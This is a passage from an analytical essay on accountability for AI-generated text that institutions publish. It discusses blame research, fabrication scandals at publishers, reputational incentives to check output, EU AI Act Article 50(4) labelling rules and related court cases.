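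Srinivasan and Abi argue that people think an algorithm is less able to intend or plan, so they hold it less responsible for the harm and are therefore less angry with the brand. This leniency is bad for readers because it gives publishers less to fear. In the earlier example, if lost business shrank in the same proportion as these ratings, the most a publisher has reason to spend on checking would fall from 28% of its margin to about 17%.

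But today's AI may not get the same leniency. Srinivasan and Abi found that people judged a brand more harshly when the algorithm had human-like features, learned by itself, did a task that required judgment, or interacted with customers. A chatbot that answers questions about the news fits all four descriptions. In two newer experiments with travel agencies, customers still reacted more strongly to an employee's failure than to an AI's, but they reacted particularly badly when the AI made things up. In McCombs School of Business' *Sorry, Siri*, Srinivasan advises companies that give an algorithm a name and personality to take more care to prevent errors and prepare for the damage.

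The leniency also harms everyone else who uses AI. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies, most of them about government services, with 3,724 people in total. In one, people read a real news story about an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy whose state-funded home care fell from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely a different algorithm or person was to make mistakes with benefits in Kentucky. The average rating was 5.3 for the algorithm and 4.8 for the person.

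People generalised more from the algorithm because they thought algorithms were all similar. The difference disappeared when Longoni and colleagues told them that states hire different contractors and that their systems have little in common. It also disappeared when people learned that a person in the other state would make the final decision with an algorithm's help.

Trust matters for public agencies because citizens who can't choose another agency can still give up on a service. In three studies, people read about a failure in Michigan's benefits offices or at a federal consumer agency, caused by either an algorithm or a person. They were then asked about applying for similar help from their own state if it used the same kind of decision-maker, an algorithm or a person. Those in the algorithm group said they would be less likely to apply. In another study, Longoni and colleagues described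 a failure in one police department and asked about trust in a second. People rated their trust at 2.5 out of 7 if the second department used an algorithm and 4.0 if it used a person.

Some of that gap probably reflects a dislike of algorithms in police work, regardless of what happened elsewhere. Longoni and colleagues did not include a comparison group of people who had read about no failure, and they estimated that expected errors accounted for about 0.4 of the gap's 1.5 points. The study therefore supports a modest spillover from one agency to another rather than a collapse of trust.

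They also found that people thought another algorithm was more likely to repeat a failure (5.1) than another brand was (4.2). A failure therefore probably hurts other newspapers less if readers remember it as "that newspaper's mistake" than if they remember it as "AI's mistake." Tirole's model describes this problem for groups with a shared reputation. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) found that when an AI chatbot or a human assistant behaved badly, people thought worse of other assistants of the same kind. When the assistant had a name, this spillover persisted for AI but not for humans.

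De Freitas (2025), in *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand*, adds that people blame a company more for an AI failure if the company has overstated what its AI can do. A publisher that advertises its AI summaries as reliable would therefore risk more blame for a bad one.

Research on human supervision supports conflicting advice. Longoni and colleagues found that keeping a person in charge prevented the spillover. Srinivasan found that participants preferred technological to human supervision of algorithms for preventing future errors, and she suggests that companies using human supervision may be wiser not to publicise it. That advice would not suit a newspaper, because its readers need to know which text an editor has checked.

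Blame can also fall on the person who was harmed. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), many mock jurors blamed an AI system for the harm. When the rules did not let them assign fault to it, they often shifted the blame to the victim or to whoever had used the AI. An institution that publishes AI text is the user in such a case, so the risk of blame could make it more careful. But some of the blame would go to the reader who believed the text, who cannot make the institution check it.

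### Five failures and their price

In November 2022, the technology site CNET began publishing AI-drafted personal finance explainers under the byline "CNET Money Staff." An online marketer and the website Futurism drew attention to them about two months later, and Futurism found basic errors, including one about compound interest. CNET paused the project, reviewed all 77 articles and corrected 41. Wikipedia's editors downgraded CNET in their ratings of news sources' reliability. Red Ventures, which had bought CNET for $500 million in 2020, sold it in 2024 for a reported price of a little over $100 million.

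*Sports Illustrated* published product reviews by writers who did not exist. Futurism reported this in November 2023 after finding one writer's portrait on a site that sells AI-generated faces. The writers' profiles had been on the magazine's site for months. The magazine's publisher, the Arena Group, removed the reviews and ended its contract with the supplier, AdVon Commerce, which had assured Arena that humans wrote them. Arena's shares fell by more than a fifth the next day. Two weeks later the company dismissed its chief executive, and early in 2024 it lost the licence to publish the magazine.

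On 18 May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list of 15 books, 10 of which did not exist. Readers noticed within two days. A freelancer had used AI to compile the list for a syndication company, King Features, and the *Sun-Times* newsroom had not approved it. The paper apologised, removed the supplement from its digital edition and did not charge subscribers for it. King Features stopped working with the freelancer.

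In July 2025 the Australian government published a report by the consultancy Deloitte on its welfare compliance system. The report cited academic works that did not exist and misquoted a court judgment. Chris Rudge, a law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors because the report credited a colleague of his with a book she had not written. The press covered the errors in August. In October the government posted a corrected version with a disclosure that Deloitte had used a language model. Deloitte gave up the last instalment of a contract worth about A$440,000, and the government said the report's recommendations still stood.

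In spring 2025, *Wired* and *Business Insider* published articles by a freelancer calling herself Margaux Blanchard, who used AI to invent people and events. *Wired* became suspicious when she could not supply ordinary payment details, and an editor at another magazine doubted her pitch about a town he could not find. Ponsford (2026), in *Press Gazette launches newsroom tool to stop AI fakes before publication*, credits his own trade magazine with exposing her, which it did that August, about three months after the articles appeared. *Wired* and *Business Insider* removed her work, and *Wired* published an account admitting that its story had not been properly fact-checked. Any harm to either publication beyond embarrassment is hard to see.

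### Who notices, and who pays

Outsiders caught most of these failures by checking things that were easy to look up. Anyone can search for a book title or match an author's portrait to one for sale on a website. Spotting the false names took no knowledge of the subject, except in the Deloitte case, where it took an academic who knew the field.

Invented quotations are harder to catch. Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, a running list of such incidents, reports that *The New York Times* attributed words to Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian opposition leader, that he had never said and that came from an AI summary of his views. A summary of a politician's views naturally sounds like the politician, so readers are unlikely to notice the error.

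The *Mississippi Free Press*, a non-profit news site, published an AI-written column in 2026 and became suspicious only when the author's invoice carried a different name. A fraudster whose invoices match the byline could presumably keep publishing. In a *Press Gazette* survey of more than 200 publishers, editors and journalists, 64% said their publication had no reliable way to check for unauthorised AI use. The magazine ran the survey as it launched a tool for such checks, so it had an interest in a high figure.

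Institutions can also mislead one another. Ponsford describes how newspapers around the world published an AI-altered picture, supplied by a Thai police force, that supposedly showed detectives dressed as showgirls for an undercover drugs raid. The newspapers relied on the police force's reputation, and their readers in turn relied on the newspapers.

None of the five cases gives a clean estimate of the reputational penalty. CNET's price fell by about 80% in four years, but advertising and search traffic were also getting worse for similar sites. Arena was already heavily in debt, it did not blame the reviews when it dismissed its chief executive, and it lost the licence after missing a payment. The drop in Arena's share price comes closest, because it happened within a day. But share prices reflect what investors expect, and investors in a small, troubled company may have been quick to sell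 on any bad news.

Deloitte's loss is easier to measure and much smaller. It gave up part of one fee and kept the rest, which is a weak deterrent for a firm of that size unless other clients also left. *RealHarm* (2025) reviewed failures of language models in real use and found that damage to reputation was the most common harm to the organisations that deployed them. Only about 20% of those incidents had severe consequences, such as a large fall in share price or the withdrawal of the system. The parcel company DPD's chatbot and another called Tessa both went offline, but switching off a chatbot may do its owner little harm if the web page it replaced still exists.

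Individuals sometimes face worse consequences than the institution. In *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026), an interviewee describes a journalist who left her position after an AI-generated image appeared in one of her reports. The interviewee pitied her because she had been busy and stressed, but thought the outcome was right. Another interviewee, who placed responsibility with management, said that companies could not "put 15,000 people in place" to check AI text.

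Dismissing a journalist punishes carelessness and may reassure readers. But if readers forgive the newspaper once the journalist has gone, it has little reason to hire more editors, and the next busy journalist will make the same mistake. Most of the people whom the study's participants held responsible had limited control over which AI tools their newsrooms used or how much time they had to check the output.

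Admitting an error is unlikely to protect an institution's reputation. Nieman Lab describes an experiment in which people trusted a news outlet's reporting less after a correction, no matter who posted it. Corrections from third parties did less to change people's mistaken beliefs than corrections from the outlet itself. Brendan Nyhan, one of the researchers, concludes that an outlet should correct itself because "you're going to take the hit anyway." His advice assumes that somebody else will find the error. If only the outlet knows that an AI invented a quotation, it can avoid the loss of trust by staying quiet, so it needs a reason other than its reputation to publish a correction.

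### Failures that nobody reported

Every case above became public, so they exaggerate how often institutions get caught. Audits give a rough idea of how many cases go undetected. If the error rate that Russell and colleagues found in American newspapers applies to all the articles they classed as AI-generated, about 4,000 of those articles contained a made-up claim in one summer. That is an average of 2.6 per newspaper in four months, or almost eight a year. The real number is higher, because they collected only some of what each paper published.

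If people notice one in a hundred of these articles, an average newspaper has about a 7.5% chance of exposure each year. If they notice one in a thousand, the chance is 0.8%. If exposure would cost the paper 5% of its margin, then under the checking condition it has reason to spend at most 2.9% of its margin on checking in the first case and 0.7% in the second. Papers vary a good deal around these averages, since most AI text came from small papers and a few chains, but neither budget would pay for much checking.

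Known failures are also weak evidence about outlets that check their work and still make mistakes. *The Daily Beast*, an American news site, tried using AI, with safeguards, to write its "cheats," 150-word summaries of news stories. Arana (2026) reports in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts* that an error still got through. One published error doesn't show that the safeguards were poor, because nobody outside the site knows how many errors they stopped, or how many the site's human writers made over the same period.

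The business site Quartz has gone much further without a known scandal. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, found that a single writer, Cris Tolomia, published at least 52 articles on 8 October 2026, or about one every nine minutes if spread over an eight-hour day. Their subjects ranged from dog breeds to drug research. Most of the output is rewritten from other outlets' stories. Tolomia has thousands of articles on the site but no photograph, biography or contact address there. *Press Gazette*'s detection tool classed one Quartz feature as entirely AI-written, which is weaker evidence of AI use than the number of articles.

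Quartz puts more work into what its regular readers see. Its newsletters appear to offer original journalism, and it recently launched an investigative podcast. The newsletters had more than a million subscribers, by Quartz's own count, when the software company Redbrick bought it in 2025. The website depends on visitors from search engines and social media, and their numbers are falling. This roughly fits Klein and Leffler's theory, since a newsletter subscriber can leave, while a visitor from a search engine may never come back however good the article is.

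Both products carry the name Quartz, though, so a visitor from a search engine may trust the website because of journalism that Quartz's editors did for other readers. If a serious error on the website made newsletter subscribers leave, Quartz would have reason to check the website too. Its owner seems to be betting that subscribers would stay or that nobody would notice the error. No scandal has tested that bet yet. The articles may be mostly accurate, since rewriting a reliable story is one of the easier tasks for a language model, or nobody may have checked them.

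Publishers already have the data to settle how much a newspaper loses when a failure becomes public. The newspaper could compare its cancellations with those of a similar paper over the same weeks, and compare subscribers who had opened the story with those who hadn't. SZ linked a four-minute quiz to cancellations five months later. A paper that had published an invented quotation could measure the effect of its mistake in the same way, but it would have little to gain from publishing the result.

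## Law and official guidance: who answers for AI text under an institution's name

A newspaper may lose no readers over an invented quotation if it keeps quiet about it, and taxpayers can't switch to another tax office when its chatbot misinforms them. Lawmakers and courts can give institutions a reason to avoid errors even where readers don't. They can require institutions to tell readers about AI, or make them compensate people harmed by AI text. The European Union's rule on AI news takes the first approach but exempts institutions that take responsibility for the text.

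### A label or a responsible editor

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required organisations to disclose when they use AI to generate or alter text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty falls on the "deployer," the organisation that decides how to use the AI system, so a newspaper answers for its staff and for freelancers who work under its control. Disclosure is not required if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing the text and either a human has reviewed it or an editor has exercised control over it.

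An institution can therefore either tell readers that AI wrote a text or vouch for the text without mentioning AI. The second option writes the claim about trusted names into law, because the institution's responsibility for the text replaces a warning. This option exists only for text, so a newspaper that publishes a realistic AI image of a politician at an event that never happened generally has to label the image, even if an editor reviewed it carefully.

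The European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026) contains detailed guidelines on Article 50, which the Commission approved on 20 July 2026. The covering document, the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), postponed formal adoption until the translations were ready. By 5 November, the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) described the guidelines as adopted and offered them in 23 languages. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means.

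Paragraphs 133 to 138 of the July text explain the exception. Human review means that somebody with relevant knowledge deliberately examines the substance of the text and at least checks the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds and uses that power in practice. It is not enough to run a spell-check, have an editorial policy that exists only on paper, get a quick approval from an editor who hasn't engaged with the content, or have another AI system review the text.

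The publisher loses the exception if AI makes a substantive change after the editor has signed the text off. If a website automatically adds bullet points or translations to finished articles, someone has to check those additions too, or the publisher has to label them.

The publisher must also be able to identify whoever holds ultimate legal responsibility for publication, which can be an individual, an editorial board or the company. The Commission wants that party's name and contact details to be easy to find, but it accepts a website's terms and conditions as a place to put them, so readers may have to search for them. It is stricter about the label that this party's responsibility replaces. A label that readers can easily miss does not count, and one of the Commission's examples is a notice in terms of use that people often don't read.

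### A council vote and a storm warning

One of the Commission's examples is an AI summary of a human-written article about a town council's decision. Suppose the council has voted 9 to 6 to close a swimming pool, and a newspaper's software cuts the reporter's story to three sentences. The summary informs the public about local government, so the labeling duty applies. The newspaper needs no label if an editor compares the summary with the story, confirms the vote and the closing date, and approves it. It does need one if the software posts the summary without review, even though an editor checked the original story. It also needs one if the editor only glances at the summary before clicking "approve," though nobody outside the newsroom could tell from the page that this had happened.

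Another example is an AI-written social media post in which a weather service warns people of a storm. The service must label the post unless a human has reviewed it, and the Commission lists safety warnings approved by a public official as an example of this exception. A label might lead a resident who distrusts AI to ignore the warning and stay at home, and the exception avoids this for reviewed warnings. An alert sent overnight with nobody on duty would need the label, so the service would have to either wake an official to review it or accept that some people will doubt it.

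If a law authorises police forces to use AI text to prevent or investigate crime, they may publish an AI-written warning about a terrorist threat without a review or a label.

If every institution obeyed the rule, a label would mean that nobody had properly checked the text, which is more useful to a reader than learning that AI had some part in it. This is also close to what people already assume. Altay and Gilardi found that readers take "AI-generated" to mean that AI did everything. The EU's optional "fully AI-generated" icon supports this reading. According to Certifico's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), it is for content with no human-made elements or editorial control apart from the prompt, and news summaries are one of the suggested uses.

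Readers would learn much less from the absence of a label. A person may have written the text, or AI may have written it and an editor checked it. The text may also fall outside the rule, as most fiction and advertising does, or the publisher may be breaking the law.

### What newsrooms can rely on

A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 June 2026, supplements the guidelines. Signatories commit to policies for human review or editorial control before publication. Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, reports that media companies that sign can qualify for the exception by applying their existing editorial procedures and professional standards. Other signatories have fewer such procedures to rely on, since an organisation such as a bank or a county council may never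 have had an editor.

In *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated or Modified Content*, Luxembourg's media regulator, ALIA, describes what the code treats as signs of genuine human oversight: an identifiable person proofreads and validates the text, that person can amend or reject what the AI proposes, and the organisation can trace these interventions afterwards.

The European Commission and a board of member states' representatives have assessed the code as adequate, so signatories can use it to show that they comply, though it doesn't guarantee that they do. An organisation that hasn't signed must demonstrate compliance in some other way and, according to the Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), may receive more requests for information.

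The European Commission (2026) lists 192 signatories to the part of the code for organisations that publish AI content. Most are technology, marketing and consulting firms, but they also include the Lithuanian news sites 15min and Delfi, several Greek news sites, the National Bank of Romania and the European Court of Auditors. The well-known newspapers of France, Germany and Spain are absent. These newspapers may see little reason to sign, because the guidelines also let media companies rely on their existing processes.

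That permission is hard to reconcile with the Commission's demand for fact-checking. In many newsrooms, an editor reads a routine story for sense, style and legal risk, and trusts the reporter for the facts. This works tolerably well when the reporter attended the meeting being covered. If AI drafted the story from a press release, nobody from the newsroom was there, and the same routine would let an invented detail through. The courts may have to decide whether such a newsroom qualifies because it followed its usual procedure or fails to qualify because nobody checked the facts.

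### The case for the exception, and the case against

The exception gives publishers a reason to check AI text, because checking lets them avoid the label and any loss of trust it would cause. Without the exception, they would have to label the text whether or not anyone had checked it.

The checking condition from the theory of reputation can show how much difference this makes. Call the old limit on checking k, as a share of margin, and suppose a label would cost the publisher a share ℓ of its margin every year. Publishing unchecked text is then worth less by the share ℓ, and the new limit is

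k + ℓ − kℓ

With a 2% chance of exposure each year and a 5% loss of margin afterwards, the limit k was 1.4%. If a label costs 4% of margin, an invented figure, the limit rises to about 5.3%. Experiments have found that labels cause small drops in ratings, but Adena and colleagues found no significant effect on newsletter requests. If labels cost publishers nothing, the exception gives them no new reason to check.

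In *Safeguarding Editorial Independence in the AI Act* (2026), the Swedish Union of Journalists and Norwegian Union of Journalists defended editorial freedom by objecting to the first draft of the code, which required procedures and documentation for human review. They thought the demands would be hard to meet in practice and raised constitutional concerns. A newsroom wouldn't want to hand a state authority a record of who changed which sentence and why. The final code partly meets the objection by deferring to existing procedures.

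The main argument against the exception is that it keeps readers from knowing how an article was produced. *AI-generated journalism*, an article in the journal *Internet Policy Review*, argues that Article 50 is unclear in many respects and may not do enough to shield readers from manipulation or help them guard against it. The guidelines, published later, have resolved some of the uncertainties, but readers still can't see whether an editor checked an unlabelled article, and polls show that most people want to be told when AI is involved.

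Publishers could also exploit the exception by skipping both the check and the label. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, gives the likely maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Under the Act, the lower of the two applies to small and medium-sized companies, so a publisher with a turnover of €20 million would face a fine of at most €600,000. Suppose labels would cost it €80,000 a year, which is 4% of a €2 million margin. If it cares only about money and the fine is the only consequence of getting caught, breaking the rule is profitable unless the chance of a maximum fine is above about 13% a year.

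Nobody knows yet what the chance is. National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the rule, and in Luxembourg a bill gives the job to ALIA. An authority can use a detector to spot AI text, but not to find out whether an editor checked it. MJRC's *AI Transparency Project Description* (2026) describes a study that will compare what European newsrooms do under the rule with what their audiences can see. The gap should show how much readers must take on faith under the exception.

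Publishers may also risk losing legal protection. The law firm Taylor Wessing links the exception to Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act, which gives news organisations some protection against having their content removed if they submit a declaration to the largest online platforms. The declaration includes a statement that they don't publish AI content without human review or editorial control. A newspaper that depends on social media for its readers may worry more about losing this protection than about a fine.

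The duty may also not apply to the institution whose name readers see. The Commission does not count an organisation as a deployer if it only distributes AI content that others made and had no authority over how they used the AI. The fictitious books in the *Chicago Sun-Times* came from a freelancer working for a syndication company. If a European newspaper printed a similar supplement on a subject of public interest, the syndication company would probably have to label it, but the newspaper might not.

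### Answers that only one person sees

Article 50(4) covers text that a fairly large number of people could read. The Commission's examples of text outside the rule include a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it. Most cited answers, and most answers from a newspaper's or public agency's own chatbot, are therefore exempt. A summary that a search engine shows to everyone who types the same words is harder to classify.

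Article 50(1) still requires the chatbot's provider to make sure people know they are talking to AI, unless that is obvious. A public authority that builds its own chatbot counts as a provider. But this duty covers only disclosure, so a citizen who gets a wrong answer has to rely on another law.

The best-known ruling on an institution's chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. In fact, the airline did not give the reduction after travel, and the chatbot's answer linked to the page stating this rule. Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

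Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission." The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. It saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, or C$812 with interest and fees.

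On this reasoning, an institution can't use its name to make an answer believable and then blame the customer for believing it. The tribunal held Air Canada liable even though the answer linked to the correct page, which is a helpful precedent for readers who rarely open links. But small-claims decisions don't bind other courts, and the award was small. If one misled customer in a hundred took the airline to a tribunal and won the same amount, each wrong answer would cost it about C$8 on average.

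Moffatt also had advantages that a newspaper reader usually lacks. The wrong answer caused a loss that could be measured as the difference between two fares. Moffatt had a screenshot of the answer and learned of the mistake when the airline refused to pay. Someone who votes differently because of a wrong summary can't prove a loss in dollars.

People who rely on wrong advice from a government may have no claim. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the US Supreme Court ruled against a retired Navy welder who had lost six months of disability benefits after a government employee gave him outdated information about how much he could earn and still qualify. The court held that bad advice from an official could not entitle him to money that Congress had not authorised. A citizen misled by a federal agency's chatbot would face the same rule.

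Warnings about errors have given some legal protection to AI companies that answer under their own names. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described as accused of embezzlement. The journalist who asked the question didn't believe the answer, and the judge gave weight to OpenAI's notices that ChatGPT can make mistakes. An airline or a newspaper could print the same notice above its chatbot, but it would then be asking customers to trust the institution while warning them that its answers may be wrong.

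### When the false words carry somebody else's name

Because newspapers can't check what AI assistants attribute to them, some American publishers have turned to trademark law, which normally stops companies from selling goods under other people's names. Their main arguments are false designation of origin and dilution. The first is that the AI answer misleads people about where the text came from. The second is that the answer damages the reputation of a famous name, which the law protects against even if nobody is confused.

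*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and its claims included trademark dilution. According to its complaint, a model had invented a *Times* article, dated January 2020, about a possible link between orange juice and a kind of lymphoma. The *New York Post* and Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, sued the AI search company Perplexity in October 2024, partly for attributing invented text to them. Encyclopaedia Britannica and its subsidiary Merriam-Webster made similar claims against Perplexity in September 2025.

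Two early rulings let publishers' lawsuits against AI companies proceed. In April 2025 a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss the trademark dilution claims that the *Daily News* and other newspapers had brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. In a decision about jurisdiction in August 2025, another judge in the same court refused to dismiss or move Dow Jones's case against Perplexity. Neither ruling settled whether false attribution by an AI assistant violates a publisher's trademark.

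If such claims succeed, they will correct some of the misplaced blame that BBC and Ipsos found. A newspaper that loses readers because of an AI company's mistake could recover money from the company, which would then have more reason to check its answers. The claims would be strongest when an assistant clearly invents an article, as with the orange juice one. They are weaker when an assistant summarises a real article badly, because companies may generally use a newspaper's name to refer to that newspaper. A small local paper would also struggle to bring a dilution claim, because federal law allows these only for names famous across the country.

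Readers can't bring these claims themselves, so someone who stopped drinking orange juice because of the invented article would depend on the *Times* noticing it.

### Press councils and a bill in New York

Press councils, through which newspapers regulate their own ethics, mostly treat AI text as they treat any other text. The German Press Council's code holds the press responsible for all editorial content, including artificially generated content, and the council's strongest sanction is a public reprimand. In Britain, most national newspapers belong to IPSO, whose accuracy rule applies however a story was written. A reader can complain without hiring a lawyer, and IPSO can order the newspaper to print a correction.

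Unlike Article 50(4), these rules concern whether the story is true. But a press council usually acts on complaints, so it mostly learns of errors that readers have already noticed. Its reprimands work by damaging a newspaper's reputation, so a newspaper whose readers are loyal or indifferent has little to fear from them.

In the United States, the First Amendment makes it hard for the government to tell newspapers what to print, but New York legislators introduced a bill in early 2026, the NY FAIR News Act, that would require news organisations to label content substantially created by generative AI and have a human review it before publication. Under EU rules, text that has been reviewed doesn't need a label, while the New York bill, as introduced, would require both. Readers would learn more about how the news was made, but a newspaper would have to carry the label even if it checked every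 sentence, so the legal duty to review would be its only new reason to check.

### Errors that nobody sees

Courts have been reluctant to make publishers pay readers for false information, even when the harm is serious and easy to prove. In 1991 an American appeals court ruled against two people who had become critically ill after using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to choose mushrooms to eat. It held that the publisher, G. P. Putnam's Sons, had no duty to check the book's accuracy. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered a column in the Austrian newspaper *Kronen Zeitung* that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, though it did not rule out claims under other laws.

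These rulings protect free expression, since publishers who were liable for every error would print much less. They also mean that "editorial responsibility" is not a promise to compensate readers. The European Media Freedom Act defines the term as effective control over what a news organisation publishes, whether or not national law makes it liable. The Commission defines it for the AI Act as ultimate legal responsibility, which sounds stronger, but Article 50(4) doesn't give readers a legal claim when a checked article misleads them.

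Defamation law does more, because it gives the people in a story a reason to look for errors. A politician whose words an AI has invented will probably notice, and can sue if the invention damages him. This raises both the chance of detection and the loss in the checking condition. Newspapers therefore have good reason to check what AI text says about people who can afford to sue. They have much less reason to check a drug dosage or a benefit rate, because readers harmed by an error may never connect the harm with the article.

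An inspector can deal with such errors better than a court because she can act without finding one first. She can pick twenty unlabelled AI summaries from last month and ask who checked each one and against what, just as a food inspector asks for temperature records even if nobody has fallen ill. This only works if the newsroom kept records, so the documentation that the Swedish and Norwegian unions objected to would also let someone other than the publisher confirm that the checks took place.
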